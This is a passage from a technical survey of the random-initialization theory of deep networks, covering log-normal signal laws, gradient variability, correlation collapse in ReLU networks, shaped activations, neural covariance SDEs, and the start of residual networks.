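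Seleznova also proves that the expected signal is at least as large with real Gaussian weights as with complex ones, though for the recurrent unit the result assumes a mild condition on the inputs. No theorem yet covers nonlinear recurrences. In Seleznova's simulations, recurrent networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU passes negative values at a reduced slope) amplified the signal faster than linear ones as $k/\sqrt n$ increased. Feedforward networks with the same activations and independent weights kept the average squared signal close to 1.

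## Plain ReLU networks

A plain ReLU network multiplies the signal by a random matrix at every layer, as a linear network does, and then sets the negative entries to zero. For a single input, this mostly adds noise. The squared signal is still close to log-normal in the proportional limit, but the variance of its logarithm is $5\tau$ instead of $2\tau$. The effect on pairs of inputs is more serious, because ReLU pulls any two inputs closer together at every layer, at any width. The network has nearly lost the difference between them long before its depth is comparable to its width.

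### The log-normal law for one input

Hanin and Nica allow every hidden layer to have its own width $n_\ell$. For an input scaled so that $|x|^2/n_{\text{in}}=1$, their theorem gives

$$\log\Phi \;\approx\; \mathcal N\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2},\,\beta\right), \qquad \beta = 5\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\frac{1}{n_\ell},$$

so $\beta=5\tau$ when all the widths are equal.

The 5 is the variance of what one neuron contributes. Each layer multiplies the squared signal by an average over its neurons, and a neuron with standard Gaussian input $g$ contributes $2\varphi(g)^2$ to that average. This term has mean 1 and mean square $4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 3 = 6$, because the fourth moment of $g$ is 3 and ReLU sets half of the draws to zero, so its variance is $6-1=5$. The same calculation for a linear neuron gives $3-1=2$. Hanin and Nica cover both cases with the formula $3/p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that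 a neuron passes its input on. For one input, a ReLU network of ratio $\tau$ therefore has the same limiting distribution of $\Phi$ as a linear network of ratio $2.5\,\tau$.

Hanin and Nica obtain the moments of $\Phi$ by counting paths. The squared signal is a sum over paths through the network, so its $k$-th moment is a sum over groups of $k$ paths. In most groups, the paths pass through $k$ different neurons in a given layer, and the layer contributes a factor of 1. With probability about $\binom k2/n_\ell$, two of the paths share a neuron, and the factor is $3/p$, which is 6 for ReLU. On average the layer contributes $1+5\binom k2/n_\ell$, and the product over all layers is close to $e^{\binom k2\beta}$, the $k$-th moment of the log-normal distribution in the theorem.

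| $\tau$ | Median of $\Phi$ | Middle 90% of draws | Share of networks above the mean of 1 | Kurtosis of an output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.68 to 1.41 | 46% | 3.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.24 to 2.49 | 36% | 4.95 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 3.2 | 13% | 445 |

The median is $e^{-5\tau/2}$, so at $\tau=1$ the squared signal in a typical network is about a twelfth of the mean.

The weights do not have to be Gaussian. Hanin and Nica require a distribution that is symmetric about zero, has finite moments and gives no single value a positive probability. Beyond the variance, its shape hardly matters, because a neuron's input is a sum over many weights, and such a sum is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of its terms. The exception is the first layer, where the input may have only one or two large entries. If $\mu_4$ is the fourth moment of the weights and $u$ is the input rescaled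 to length 1, this layer adds

$$\frac{2(\mu_4-3)}{n_1}\sum_i u_i^4$$

to $\beta$. For uniformly distributed weights $\mu_4=1.8$, so the correction is at most $2.4/n_1$ in size. In a network of 100 layers of 1,000 neurons it changes $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4976 at worst.

The theorem comes with an error bound. The largest gap between the distribution function of $\log\Phi$ and that of the Gaussian is at most of order

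$$\Big(\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n_\ell^2}\Big)^{1/5},$$

which for equal widths is $(\tau/n)^{1/5}$. The constant in front depends on the moments of the weights, and holds uniformly only while $\beta$ stays within fixed limits above zero. Halving this bound at fixed $\tau$ takes a 32-fold increase in width. The true convergence is almost certainly much faster, at least for Gaussian weights. In that case Noci and colleagues found the exact kurtosis of an output, $3(1+5/n)^d$. At $\tau=1$ it is 11% below its limit for width 100 and 1.2% below for width 1,000, an error of order $1/n$.

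Very narrow ReLU networks can also fail in a way that the log-normal law doesn't describe. In each layer, all $n$ neurons receive negative inputs with probability $2^{-n}$, which makes the network's output zero regardless of the later layers. This happens in about 9% of networks with 100 layers of 10 neurons, but is negligible at width 100.

Noci and colleagues also let the depth grow as a power of the width. If depth grows more slowly than width, the output on one input converges to a Gaussian. If the two grow in proportion, the moments converge to those of a standard Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal variable. If depth grows faster, every even moment from the fourth on diverges. In the proportional case, Hanin and Nica's theorem also gives convergence of the distribution, which does not follow from convergence of the moments alone. In Noci and colleagues' simulations with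 10,000 random networks of width 100 and depths from 1 to 50, the output moved away from the Gaussian and stayed close to the product of the Gaussian and log-normal variables.

### The size of gradients

The input-output Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden layer with respect to the input. It describes how a small change in the input changes that layer's activations, and backpropagation uses the same kind of matrix to carry the gradient from one hidden layer back to an earlier one. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so $J$ is a product of weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero.

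Which neurons are active depends on the input and the weights, but a symmetry keeps this from making $J$ much harder to analyse than a product of independent matrices. For a neuron with weights $w$, let $h$ be the activations in the layer below and $v$ the change in them caused by a small change in the input. The neuron is active if $w\cdot h>0$, and it then contributes $(w\cdot v)^2$ to the squared size of the change in the next layer. Replacing $w$ by $-w$ switches the neuron between active and inactive but leaves $(w\cdot v)^2$ unchanged. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the neuron is active with probability $1/2$, independently of $(w\cdot v)^2$.

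For any fixed direction $u$, the squared length of $Ju$, suitably normalized, follows the same log-normal law as the signal, with the same $\beta$. This holds even with random biases, as long as their distribution is symmetric too.

Practitioners call the instability that comes from tiny or huge gradients the vanishing and exploding gradient problem. He initialization prevents it on average. But the gradient for a weight is the activation below it times the backward signal from above, so wherever the weight is, its gradient is affected by randomness from nearly every layer. At $\tau=0.01$ the middle 90% of squared gradient lengths lie within a factor of about 2 of each other, and at $\tau=1$ they span a factor of about 1,600. So $\tau$ measures how severe the problem is in a ReLU network at initialization. The theorem describes the length of $Ju$, whereas the gradient for a single weight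 is an inner product of such a vector with another one, which can vary more. The neural tangent kernel is a sum of products of these gradients, so it is random too.

In a network with 49 hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and one of 20, the wide layers contribute $49/2000=0.0245$ to the sum of $1/n_\ell$, and the narrow layer contributes $1/20=0.05$, about two thirds of the total. This gives $\beta\approx0.37$, compared with 0.125 for 50 layers of 2,000 neurons. A network with 50 equal layers would have the same $\beta$ with about 670 neurons in each. Making the 49 wide layers infinitely wide would lower $\beta$ only to 0.25, about the same as adding 20 neurons to the narrow layer. The log-normal approximation is less accurate with such a narrow layer but still usable, giving a variance of 0.45 for $\Phi$ where the exact value is 0.41.

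Milder unevenness in layer widths has a much smaller effect. *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports an experiment on 20-layer networks with widths drawn at random between $1000-v$ and $1000+v$. The size of the gradient stayed closest to its ideal value, and varied least, when $v$ was small. At the largest setting, $v=500$, the sum of $1/n_\ell$ is on average only about 10% larger than for layers of equal width, so Hanin and Nica's formula predicts a modest effect.

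### Two inputs at infinite width

Let $\rho_\ell$ be the correlation between the activations of layer $\ell$ for two inputs. At infinite width it follows a deterministic rule,

$$\rho_{\ell+1} = f(\rho_\ell) = \frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho_\ell^2} + \rho_\ell\arccos(-\rho_\ell)\Big),$$

which starts from the correlation $\rho_0$ of the inputs themselves. ReLU never returns a negative number, so two activation vectors can be at most at right angles. Even two exactly opposite inputs have correlation 0 after one layer. Inputs that start at right angles have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.74 after five.

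The only fixed point of the rule is $\rho=1$, and every pair of inputs converges to it. This is correlation collapse. Close to the fixed point,

$$1-\rho_{\ell+1} \approx (1-\rho_\ell) - \frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,(1-\rho_\ell)^{3/2}.$$

The last term becomes small faster than $1-\rho$ itself, so the approach slows down as it proceeds. Trying a solution of the form $K/\ell^2$ gives $K = 9\pi^2/2 \approx 44$, and hence

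$$1-\rho_\ell \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2\,\ell^2}, \qquad \theta_\ell \approx \frac{3\pi}{\ell}$$

for large $\ell$, where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between the two activation vectors. Two inputs that start at right angles are about 5 degrees apart after 100 layers.

Although the network sends all inputs to nearly the same place, the mean squared length of $Ju$ is the same at every depth, because the collapse acts much more strongly on large angles than on small ones. A layer shrinks the squared angle by a fraction proportional to the angle, so an infinitesimal change of input keeps its size on average. A very deep ReLU network therefore computes a rough function, which has steep local slopes but changes little between distant inputs.

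### Finite networks collapse faster

Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 random networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons, and gave each network two inputs with correlation 0.3. The infinite-width rule predicts that $1-\rho$ is a little under 0.002 in the last layer of every network. In the simulations, the median of $1-\rho$ fell faster than the rule predicts, and the last-layer values varied across networks by several orders of magnitude.

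To explain the difference, they kept the terms that the infinite-width rule discards:

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \approx f(\rho_\ell) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mu(\rho_\ell) + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\sigma(\rho_\ell)\,\xi_\ell .$$

Here $\xi_\ell$ is a standard Gaussian, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed functions that they computed. Simulations of this one-dimensional recursion closely matched the behaviour of the full networks. They attribute the faster collapse to $\sigma(\rho)$ tending to zero as $\rho$ tends to 1, which traps the correlation there, as in deep linear networks. In a ReLU network, this trapping adds to a collapse that would happen anyway.

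Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measured the two effects separately. For small angles and large widths, they show that the quantity $\log\sin^2\theta$ falls from one layer to the next by an average of

$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\,\theta_\ell + \frac{2}{n},$$

with a variance of about $8/n$. The first term is the infinite-width collapse, and the second is a finite-width effect with a simple origin. Two inputs at a small angle activate almost the same neurons, about $n/2$ of them, and on those neurons the network is linear. The pair therefore behaves like two inputs to a linear network of half the width. In a linear network the gap $1-|\rho|$ typically shrinks like $e^{-\tau}$, so here the finite-width effect alone shrinks it like $e^{-2\tau}$.

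If the angle follows its infinite-width path, $\theta_\ell\approx3\pi/\ell$, the first term becomes $2/\ell$ and equals the second at $\ell=n$. Well before layer $n$, the activation function causes most of the collapse, and the angle shrinks like $1/\ell$. Well beyond layer $n$, most of the collapse comes from the randomness of the weights, and the angle shrinks exponentially.

Jakub and Nica tested the formulas on 5,000 networks of width 256 with two inputs 0.1 radians apart. The predicted and simulated distributions of the angle were statistically indistinguishable at both layer 1 and layer 30. They also trained 45 architectures on three standard image datasets, ten times each, and found that those with smaller predicted angles at initialization tended to reach lower test accuracy. Each run was a single pass over the data, so the experiment measures how quickly the networks start learning.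 The networks with smaller predicted angles are also the deeper and narrower ones, which may be harder to train for other reasons.

### A stochastic equation for the gap

The correlation in a ReLU network has no SDE limit like the one for linear networks, because its mean change in one layer, $f(\rho)-\rho$, does not shrink as the width $n$ grows. After a fixed number of layers, say 50, the correlation is near 1. On the time scale $t=\ell/n$ of the proportional limit, those layers span a time of $50/n$, which goes to 0. The limiting correlation therefore equals $\rho_0$ at $t=0$ and 1 at every later time, and no SDE has a solution that jumps like this. Changing the activation function with the width so that $f(\rho)-\rho$ is of order $1/n$ removes the problem.

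For an unmodified network, Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, magnify the region near 1 instead. They study

$$q_\ell = \ell^2\,(1-\rho_\ell),$$

which at infinite width settles at $9\pi^2/2$. Moving up one layer multiplies $\ell^2$ by about $1+2/\ell$, and the infinite-width rule then gives

$$q_{\ell+1} \approx q_\ell + \frac1\ell\Big(2q_\ell - \frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,q_\ell^{3/2}\Big).$$

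With $\ell=tn$, the factor $1/\ell$ is $\frac1n\cdot\frac1t$, so the change per layer is now of order $1/n$, as an SDE requires. Adding the finite-width terms gives, for the logarithm of $q$,

$$d\log q_t = \Big[\frac2t\Big(1-\frac{\sqrt2}{3\pi}\sqrt{q_t}\Big) - 2\Big]dt + 2\sqrt2\,dB_t .$$

The term with $2/t$ pulls $q$ towards its infinite-width value, strongly in the early layers and weakly in later ones. The constant $-2$ and the noise are Jakub and Nica's finite-width mean and variance, summed over $n$ layers. Li and Nica state their theorem for $q_t$ itself with a drift term of $-2q_t$, but their own layer-by-layer expansion gives $+2q_t$. The logarithmic form above, which they used in their simulations, agrees with the expansion.

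Their theorem proves convergence only from a positive time $t_0$, because the drift is infinite at $t=0$, and they leave open what the starting value should be. In simulations, they replaced $1/t$ with its value one step later. The result depended little on the starting value and matched the distribution in networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons.

A change of variable removes the singularity. Let $v_t = t/\sqrt{q_t}$, which is $1/(n\sqrt{1-\rho})$ at layer $tn$. Itô's formula gives

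$$dv_t = \Big(\frac{\sqrt2}{3\pi} + 2v_t\Big)dt + \sqrt2\,v_t\,dB_t ,$$

where the sign of the noise is immaterial. For two distinct inputs $1/(n\sqrt{1-\rho_0})$ tends to zero as the width grows, so the natural starting value is $v_0=0$. The equation is linear and has an explicit solution, so that in the last layer $1-\rho_d$ is distributed approximately as

$$\frac{9\pi^2}{2d^2}\left(\frac{\tau}{A_\tau}\right)^2, \qquad A_\tau = \int_0^\tau e^{\,u+\sqrt2 B_u}\,du .$$

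The first factor is the infinite-width prediction, and the second is a random correction whose distribution depends only on $\tau$. For small $\tau$ the integral is close to $\tau$ and the correction is close to 1. At $\tau=0.1$ the median correction is about 0.9, so the infinite-width rule describes a typical network well. At $\tau=1$ the median gap is between a quarter and a third of the infinite-width prediction. For large $\tau$ the integral grows roughly like $e^{\tau}$, and the gap shrinks like $e^{-2\tau}$.

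## Networks whose activation function approaches a straight line

In a plain ReLU network, the activation function causes most of the correlation collapse until the depth is comparable to the width. A linear network avoids this part of the collapse but can compute only linear functions. Shaping is a compromise in which the activation function comes closer to a straight line as the network grows, so each layer has a smaller nonlinear effect and the total effect stays moderate.

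### Tuning the activation function to the depth

Shaping began as an attempt to train deep networks without the standard skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or normalization layers, which rescale the activations during training. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, studied how an infinitely wide network maps the correlation between two inputs to the correlation between their outputs. In a deep unmodified network this map is almost constant, and they argue that such a network either trains very slowly or generalizes poorly under gradient descent.

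Deep Kernel Shaping scales and shifts the input and output of the activation function using four constants. A numerical solver chooses them so that the signal keeps a steady size, uncorrelated inputs give uncorrelated outputs, and the slope of the whole network's correlation map at $\rho=1$ has a modest value, 1.5 in the experiments. A slope of exactly 1 would make the network linear.

They tested the method on 101-layer image classifiers with no skip connections or normalization. These networks fitted the training images in the ImageNet dataset as fast as standard residual networks did, but only with K-FAC, an optimizer that corrects each gradient step with an estimate of the loss function's curvature. With stochastic gradient descent, the networks trained more slowly than standard ones. They also overfitted more. Under K-FAC, ReLU did worse than other activation functions. Scaling the input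 of a ReLU has the same effect as scaling its output, so one of the method's four constants is redundant for ReLU.

Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope $s$ for negative ones. At infinite width, one layer changes the correlation by

$$\rho \;\to\; \rho + \frac{(1-s)^2}{\pi(1+s^2)}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

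Setting $s=0$ gives the ReLU rule, and $s=1$ leaves the correlation unchanged. A binary search finds the $s$ for which two uncorrelated inputs reach a chosen correlation, 0.9 or 0.95, at the last layer. For a target of 0.9, the formula gives $s\approx0.57$ with 100 layers and $s\approx0.95$ with 10,000. In very deep networks, $1-s$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the depth.

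Zhang and colleagues report these ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, after 90 passes through the training data. The plain and shaped networks have no skip connections or normalization.

| Layers | Optimizer | Plain ReLU | Shaped leaky ReLU | Standard residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SGD | 63.7 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| 50 | K-FAC | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| 101 | SGD | 41.6 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 71.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

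Shaping the activation function helped most in the deeper network trained with SGD. Batch normalization, the usual remedy, raised the plain 101-layer network's accuracy under SGD only from 41.6% to 43.4%. With K-FAC and twice as much training, the shaped 50-layer network came within 0.6 points of the residual network.

Both methods tune the activation function with an infinite-width formula that depends on depth but not width, so they don't account for the noise from random weights.

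### Drift from the bend, noise from the weights

Li and colleagues worked out how the activation function must depend on the width for the covariance matrix $\Phi$ to have a useful proportional limit. Their shaped ReLU is

$$\varphi_s(x) = s_+\max(x,0)+s_-\min(x,0), \qquad s_\pm = 1+\frac{c_\pm}{\sqrt n},$$

with fixed constants $c_+$ and $c_-$. It helps to split this function into a straight part and a bent part:

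$$\varphi_s(x) = A\,x + B\,|x|, \qquad A=\frac{s_++s_-}{2}, \qquad B=\frac{s_+-s_-}{2}=\frac{c_+-c_-}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Let $g$ and $g'$ be standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, representing what one neuron receives on two inputs. The next correlation, apart from noise, is the mean of $\varphi_s(g)\varphi_s(g')$ divided by the mean of $\varphi_s(g)^2$, which is $A^2+B^2$. The cross terms, such as $g\,|g'|$, average to zero because reversing both signs reverses the term. This leaves

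$$\frac{A^2\rho+B^2\,\mathbb E|gg'|}{A^2+B^2} = \rho+\frac{B^2}{A^2+B^2}\big(\mathbb E|gg'|-\rho\big), \qquad \mathbb E|gg'|=\frac2\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho\Big).$$

The bend $B$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ but enters squared, so the mean change per layer is of order $1/n$, as an SDE requires. To leading order it is $\nu(\rho)/n$, where

$$\nu(\rho)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}-\rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

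The noise from averaging over $n$ neurons is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and, since $\varphi_s$ is nearly the identity, has the same covariance as in a linear network, up to a vanishing correction. Li and colleagues prove that the covariance matrix converges to the solution of

$$d\Phi_t=b(\Phi_t)\,dt+\Sigma(\Phi_t)^{1/2}dB_t, \qquad b(\Phi)^{\alpha\beta}=\nu(\rho^{\alpha\beta})\sqrt{\Phi^{\alpha\alpha}\Phi^{\beta\beta}},$$

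run for time $\tau$ from the covariance matrix of the inputs, with the same $\Sigma$ as in a deep linear network. They call it the Neural Covariance SDE.

The activation function appears only in the drift $b$, which depends on the slopes only through $c_+-c_-$, because equal slopes would make $\varphi_s$ a straight line. For a single input, $\rho=1$ and $\nu(1)=0$, so the size of the signal has no drift and $\log\Phi$ tends to $\mathcal N(-\tau,2\tau)$. Shaping thus reduces the variance of the log-signal from $5\tau$, as in a plain ReLU network, to $2\tau$, as in a linear network. For two different inputs, $\nu$ is positive and the drift pulls them together.

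The correlation of two inputs obeys an equation of its own:

$$d\rho=\Big[\nu(\rho)-\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\Big]dt+(1-\rho^2)\,dB_t .$$

It becomes simpler when rewritten for the angle $\theta=\arccos\rho$:

$$d\theta=-\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\big(1-\theta\cot\theta\big)\,dt+\sin\theta\,dB_t .$$

The random weights contribute no drift to the angle $\theta$ between two inputs, so on average only the bend in the activation function makes it smaller. In a linear network, two inputs can end up pointing in the same direction or in opposite directions. In a very deep shaped network, however, every pair ends at angle zero, because the drift grows without bound as $\theta$ approaches $\pi$ and pushes the angle back down.

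When $\theta$ is near zero, the drift is of order $\theta^2$, which is negligible compared with noise of order $\theta$. The gap $1-\rho$ then typically shrinks like $e^{-\tau}$, as in a linear network. Shaping slows the collapse that the activation function causes, but random weights still cause collapse in a network much deeper than it is wide.

### Why the slopes must approach 1 at the rate $1/\sqrt n$

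Suppose the slopes are $1+c_\pm/n^p$ for some other exponent $p$. The drift per layer is then of order $n^{-2p}$, and $\tau n$ layers add up to a total of order $\tau n^{1-2p}$. Li and colleagues prove that, when $d/n$ tends to a positive constant and $c_+\neq c_-$, there are three possible limits:

- For $p<\tfrac12$ the total drift diverges, and the correlation jumps to 1 at once. The unmodified ReLU network is the case $p=0$.
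- For $p=\tfrac12$ the correlation follows the equation above.
- For $p>\tfrac12$ the total drift vanishes, and the correlation behaves as in a linear network.

The product of the drift coefficient $(c_+-c_-)^2/2\pi$ and the time $\tau$ gives the scale of the drift. With $c_+-c_-=1$, $\tau=1$ and a width of 10,000, this product is 0.16 for $p=\tfrac12$, and the corresponding totals are 16 for $p=\tfrac14$ and 0.0016 for $p=\tfrac34$. Zhang and colleagues move uncorrelated inputs to a correlation of 0.9, which requires a product of about 4.5, or $c_+-c_-\approx5.3$ at $\tau=1$.

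Exponents $0<p<\tfrac12$ give a degenerate limit only because the depth grows in proportion to the width. Li and Nica show that a depth of order $n^{2p}$ keeps the total drift finite. Since $d/n$ then tends to zero, the noise disappears and the correlation follows the ordinary differential equation $d\rho=\nu(\rho)\,dt$, which Zhang and colleagues had derived by taking the width to infinity first (certain residual networks lead to the same equation). Bringing the slopes to 1 at the rate $1/\sqrt d$ thus fixes the total drift at any width, but the total noise still depends on $\tau$.

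To measure the effect of the noise, Li and colleagues repeated their plain ReLU simulation with a shaped ReLU, keeping the 150 layers of 150 neurons and the starting correlation of 0.3. They set $c_+=0$ and $c_-=-1$, which makes the slope for negative inputs 0.92. The infinite-width equation predicts a final correlation of about 0.38 in every network. This prediction was poor, and the simulated final correlations had a wide and strongly skewed distribution, which the SDE matched closely.

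The spread is large because over this depth the noise alone gives $\operatorname{artanh}\rho$ a standard deviation of 1. One standard deviation either side of the starting value covers correlations from $-0.60$ to $0.86$. Solving the SDE took 100 time steps, and this number does not grow with the width. Someone tuning a shaped network can therefore predict the whole distribution of correlations with little computation, without building the network.

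### Smooth activations and exploding signals

For a smooth activation function with $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\varphi'(0)=1$, Li and colleagues use

$$\varphi_s(x)=s\,\varphi(x/s), \qquad s=a\sqrt n .$$

A larger $s$ magnifies the region around zero, where $\varphi$ is nearly straight. The first terms of its Taylor series are

$$\varphi_s(x)=x+\frac{\varphi''(0)}{2s}x^2+\frac{\varphi'''(0)}{6s^2}x^3+\dots$$

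When a neuron's input has variance $\Phi$, the mean of $\varphi_s^2$ is $\Phi+\kappa\,\Phi^2/s^2$ to this order, with

$$\kappa=\tfrac34\varphi''(0)^2+\varphi'''(0).$$

The constant $c$ divides this by its value at $\Phi=1$. The mean change per layer is then $\frac{\kappa}{a^2n}\Phi(\Phi-1)$, and the signal obeys

$$d\Phi=\frac{\kappa}{a^2}\,\Phi(\Phi-1)\,dt+\sqrt2\,\Phi\,dB_t .$$

Unlike in a ReLU network, the size of the signal has a drift, whose effect depends on the sign of $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is negative, the drift pulls the signal back towards 1. If $\kappa$ is positive, the drift pushes a signal that noise has lifted above 1 further up, at a rate proportional to $\Phi^2$ once the signal is large. Growth at that rate reaches infinity in finite time, and Li and colleagues prove that the equation explodes in this way with positive probability exactly when $\kappa>0$. The signal in a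 finite network stays finite, but it can grow until $\varphi_s$ is no longer close to a straight line and the approximation fails.

For tanh, $\varphi''(0)=0$ and $\varphi'''(0)=-2$, so $\kappa=-2$ and no explosion occurs. The logarithm of the signal obeys

$$d\log\Phi=\Big[\frac{2}{a^2}(1-\Phi)-1\Big]dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t .$$

When $\Phi$ is small, the drift is close to $2/a^2-1$. If $a^2<2$, this is positive and keeps the signal from shrinking to zero. For $a=1$, the distribution of $\Phi$ converges to an exponential distribution with mean $\tfrac12$ as $\tau$ grows. In a linear or shaped ReLU network, the spread of $\log\Phi$ grows without limit, but the curvature of tanh keeps it bounded. If $a^2>2$, the activation function is too close to a straight line to limit the spread this way, and the signal shrinks to zero as in a linear network.

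Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, is a smooth approximation of ReLU. Shifted and rescaled to meet the two conditions at zero, it becomes $\varphi(x)=2\log\frac{1+e^x}{2}$, with $\varphi''(0)=\tfrac12$ and $\varphi'''(0)=0$. This gives $\kappa=\tfrac{3}{16}$, which is positive, so the signal can explode. With $a=1$, a signal that starts at $\Phi=2$ would reach infinity at $\tau\approx3.7$ even without noise.

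Centring softplus at another point $x_0$ changes the constant to

$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac74-e^{x_0}}{(1+e^{x_0})^2},$$

which is negative or zero once $x_0\ge\log\tfrac74\approx0.56$. Li and colleagues print the threshold as $\log\tfrac54$, but the derivatives they list add up to $\tfrac74$. They also cite a shift of about 0.41 that Martens and colleagues found numerically, and judge it stable. With the corrected threshold it is slightly unstable, with $\kappa\approx0.04$.

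The drift for two inputs is

$$b^{\alpha\beta}=\frac{\varphi''(0)^2}{4a^2}\Big(\Phi^{\alpha\alpha}\Phi^{\beta\beta}+\Phi^{\alpha\beta}(2\Phi^{\alpha\beta}-3)\Big)+\frac{\varphi'''(0)}{2a^2}\,\Phi^{\alpha\beta}\big(\Phi^{\alpha\alpha}+\Phi^{\beta\beta}-2\big).$$

The term with $\varphi'''(0)$ changes the sizes of the two signals and their inner product proportionately, so it cancels out of the correlation. When the signals have size 1, the other term is a multiple of $(1-\rho)(1-2\rho)$, which pulls the correlation of any two distinct inputs towards $\tfrac12$. This term is zero for tanh, so the correlation in a shaped tanh network follows exactly the same equation as in a linear network, and the activation function affects only the sizes of the signals.

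The critical exponent is again $\tfrac12$. If $s$ grows like $n^p$ with $p>\tfrac12$, the network behaves like a linear one. If $p<\tfrac12$ and $\kappa>0$, the signal has already vanished or exploded at any positive time. If $p<\tfrac12$ and $\kappa\le0$, the covariance is constant at all positive times.

### Why no fixed kernel gives the limiting prior

A Gaussian process is determined by its kernel, which gives the covariance of the outputs for each pair of inputs. Averaging $\Phi^{\alpha\beta}$ over random draws of a shaped network also gives a kernel, but the Gaussian process with that kernel matches the network's covariances and not its full output distribution. For example, the output of a shaped ReLU network on a single input has the same heavy-tailed distribution as the output of a linear network.

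Even the exact joint distribution for every pair of inputs does not determine the prior. With three inputs, the noise in $\Phi^{12}$ and the noise in $\Phi^{13}$ have covariance

$$\Phi^{11}\Phi^{23}+\Phi^{13}\Phi^{12},$$

which involves the third pair. If inputs 2 and 3 are almost identical, the two entries move together from layer to layer. If all three inputs are at right angles, the two entries at first move independently. The distribution of the outputs on $m$ inputs therefore requires the equation for all $m(m+1)/2$ entries of $\Phi$ at once.

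For a linear network with one output, the prior reduces to a Gaussian process multiplied by a single random scale. This does not hold for ReLU networks because of the drift in their covariance SDE. Bayesian prediction is therefore much harder than with a Gaussian process, and Li and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to compute or sample from the posterior under this SDE.

### Letting the signal shrink instead

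*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies networks that approach a straight line with no change to the activation function. The networks use bounded smooth functions such as tanh and sine, have no biases, and have weights scaled so that a very small signal neither grows nor shrinks. The width goes to infinity before the depth, so $\tau$ is zero, whereas Li and colleagues hold $\tau$ fixed at a positive value and change the activation function with the width.

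In their networks nothing restores the signal to size 1 after each layer. With $\varphi'(0)=1$, the variance $K_\ell$ of a neuron's input changes by about $\kappa K_\ell^2$ per layer, with the same $\kappa$ as above. If $\kappa$ is negative, the variance decays like

$$K_\ell\approx\frac{1}{|\kappa|\,\ell}.$$

In a tanh network, the variance of the signal is about 0.005 after 100 layers. Each neuron then uses only a short, nearly straight stretch of the activation function around zero. The decaying signal has the same effect as the factor $s$ in a shaped network, and the condition for stability is the same except in the borderline case $\kappa=0$.

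Combette and colleagues find that the correlation between a network's representations of two inputs depends on those inputs at infinite depth only if $\varphi''(0)=0$. Otherwise it tends to $\tfrac12$ or 1, the values at which $(1-\rho)(1-2\rho)$ in the SDE for shaped networks is zero. When $\varphi''(0)=0$, as for tanh and sine, the final correlation is the input correlation plus a finite correction, which is small for inputs of moderate size.

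They treat finite width as a source of error around this limit. With Gaussian weights, the relative error in the correlation after $\ell$ layers is of order $\sqrt{\ell/n}$. This agrees with the noise term $(1-\rho^2)\,dB_t$ in the SDE, whose effect grows like $\sqrt t$ at first. The SDE also gives the full distribution of the correlation when the depth is comparable to the width and the error is no longer small.

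Most of this error comes from the Gaussian weights, not the activation function. A square orthogonal matrix preserves every length and angle, so a nearly linear layer with orthogonal weights adds very little noise. Combette and colleagues estimate that with such weights the relative error stays of order $1/\sqrt n$ at any depth.

In simulations of sine networks 512 neurons wide, correlations fluctuated randomly around the infinite-width prediction under Gaussian weights but stayed close to it under orthogonal weights. A second experiment used 256 layers of 256 neurons to test the prediction that the mean square of the output's derivatives with respect to the input falls like $1/\ell$. The prediction held with both kinds of weights up to a depth of about $n$, and beyond that only with orthogonal weights.

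## Residual networks with branches of constant strength

Shaping keeps very deep networks usable by changing the activation function. The more common remedy is the skip connection, which copies a layer's input and adds it to the layer's output, called the residual branch. If the branch's strength does not change with the network's depth, small fluctuations still build up from layer to layer, and the ratio $\tau$ still determines the limiting prior.

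### A layer with a skip connection

Li and colleagues, in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, study the ReLU network

$$z_0=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}W_0x,\qquad z_\ell=\alpha\,z_{\ell-1}+\lambda\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\;W_\ell\,\varphi(z_{\ell-1}),\qquad z_{\text{out}}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}W_{\text{out}}z_d ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the skip coefficient and $\lambda$ the branch coefficient. Setting $\alpha=0$ and $\lambda=1$ gives back the plain ReLU network. Given the last hidden layer, the outputs are again Gaussian, now with variance $\Phi=|z_d|^2/n$.

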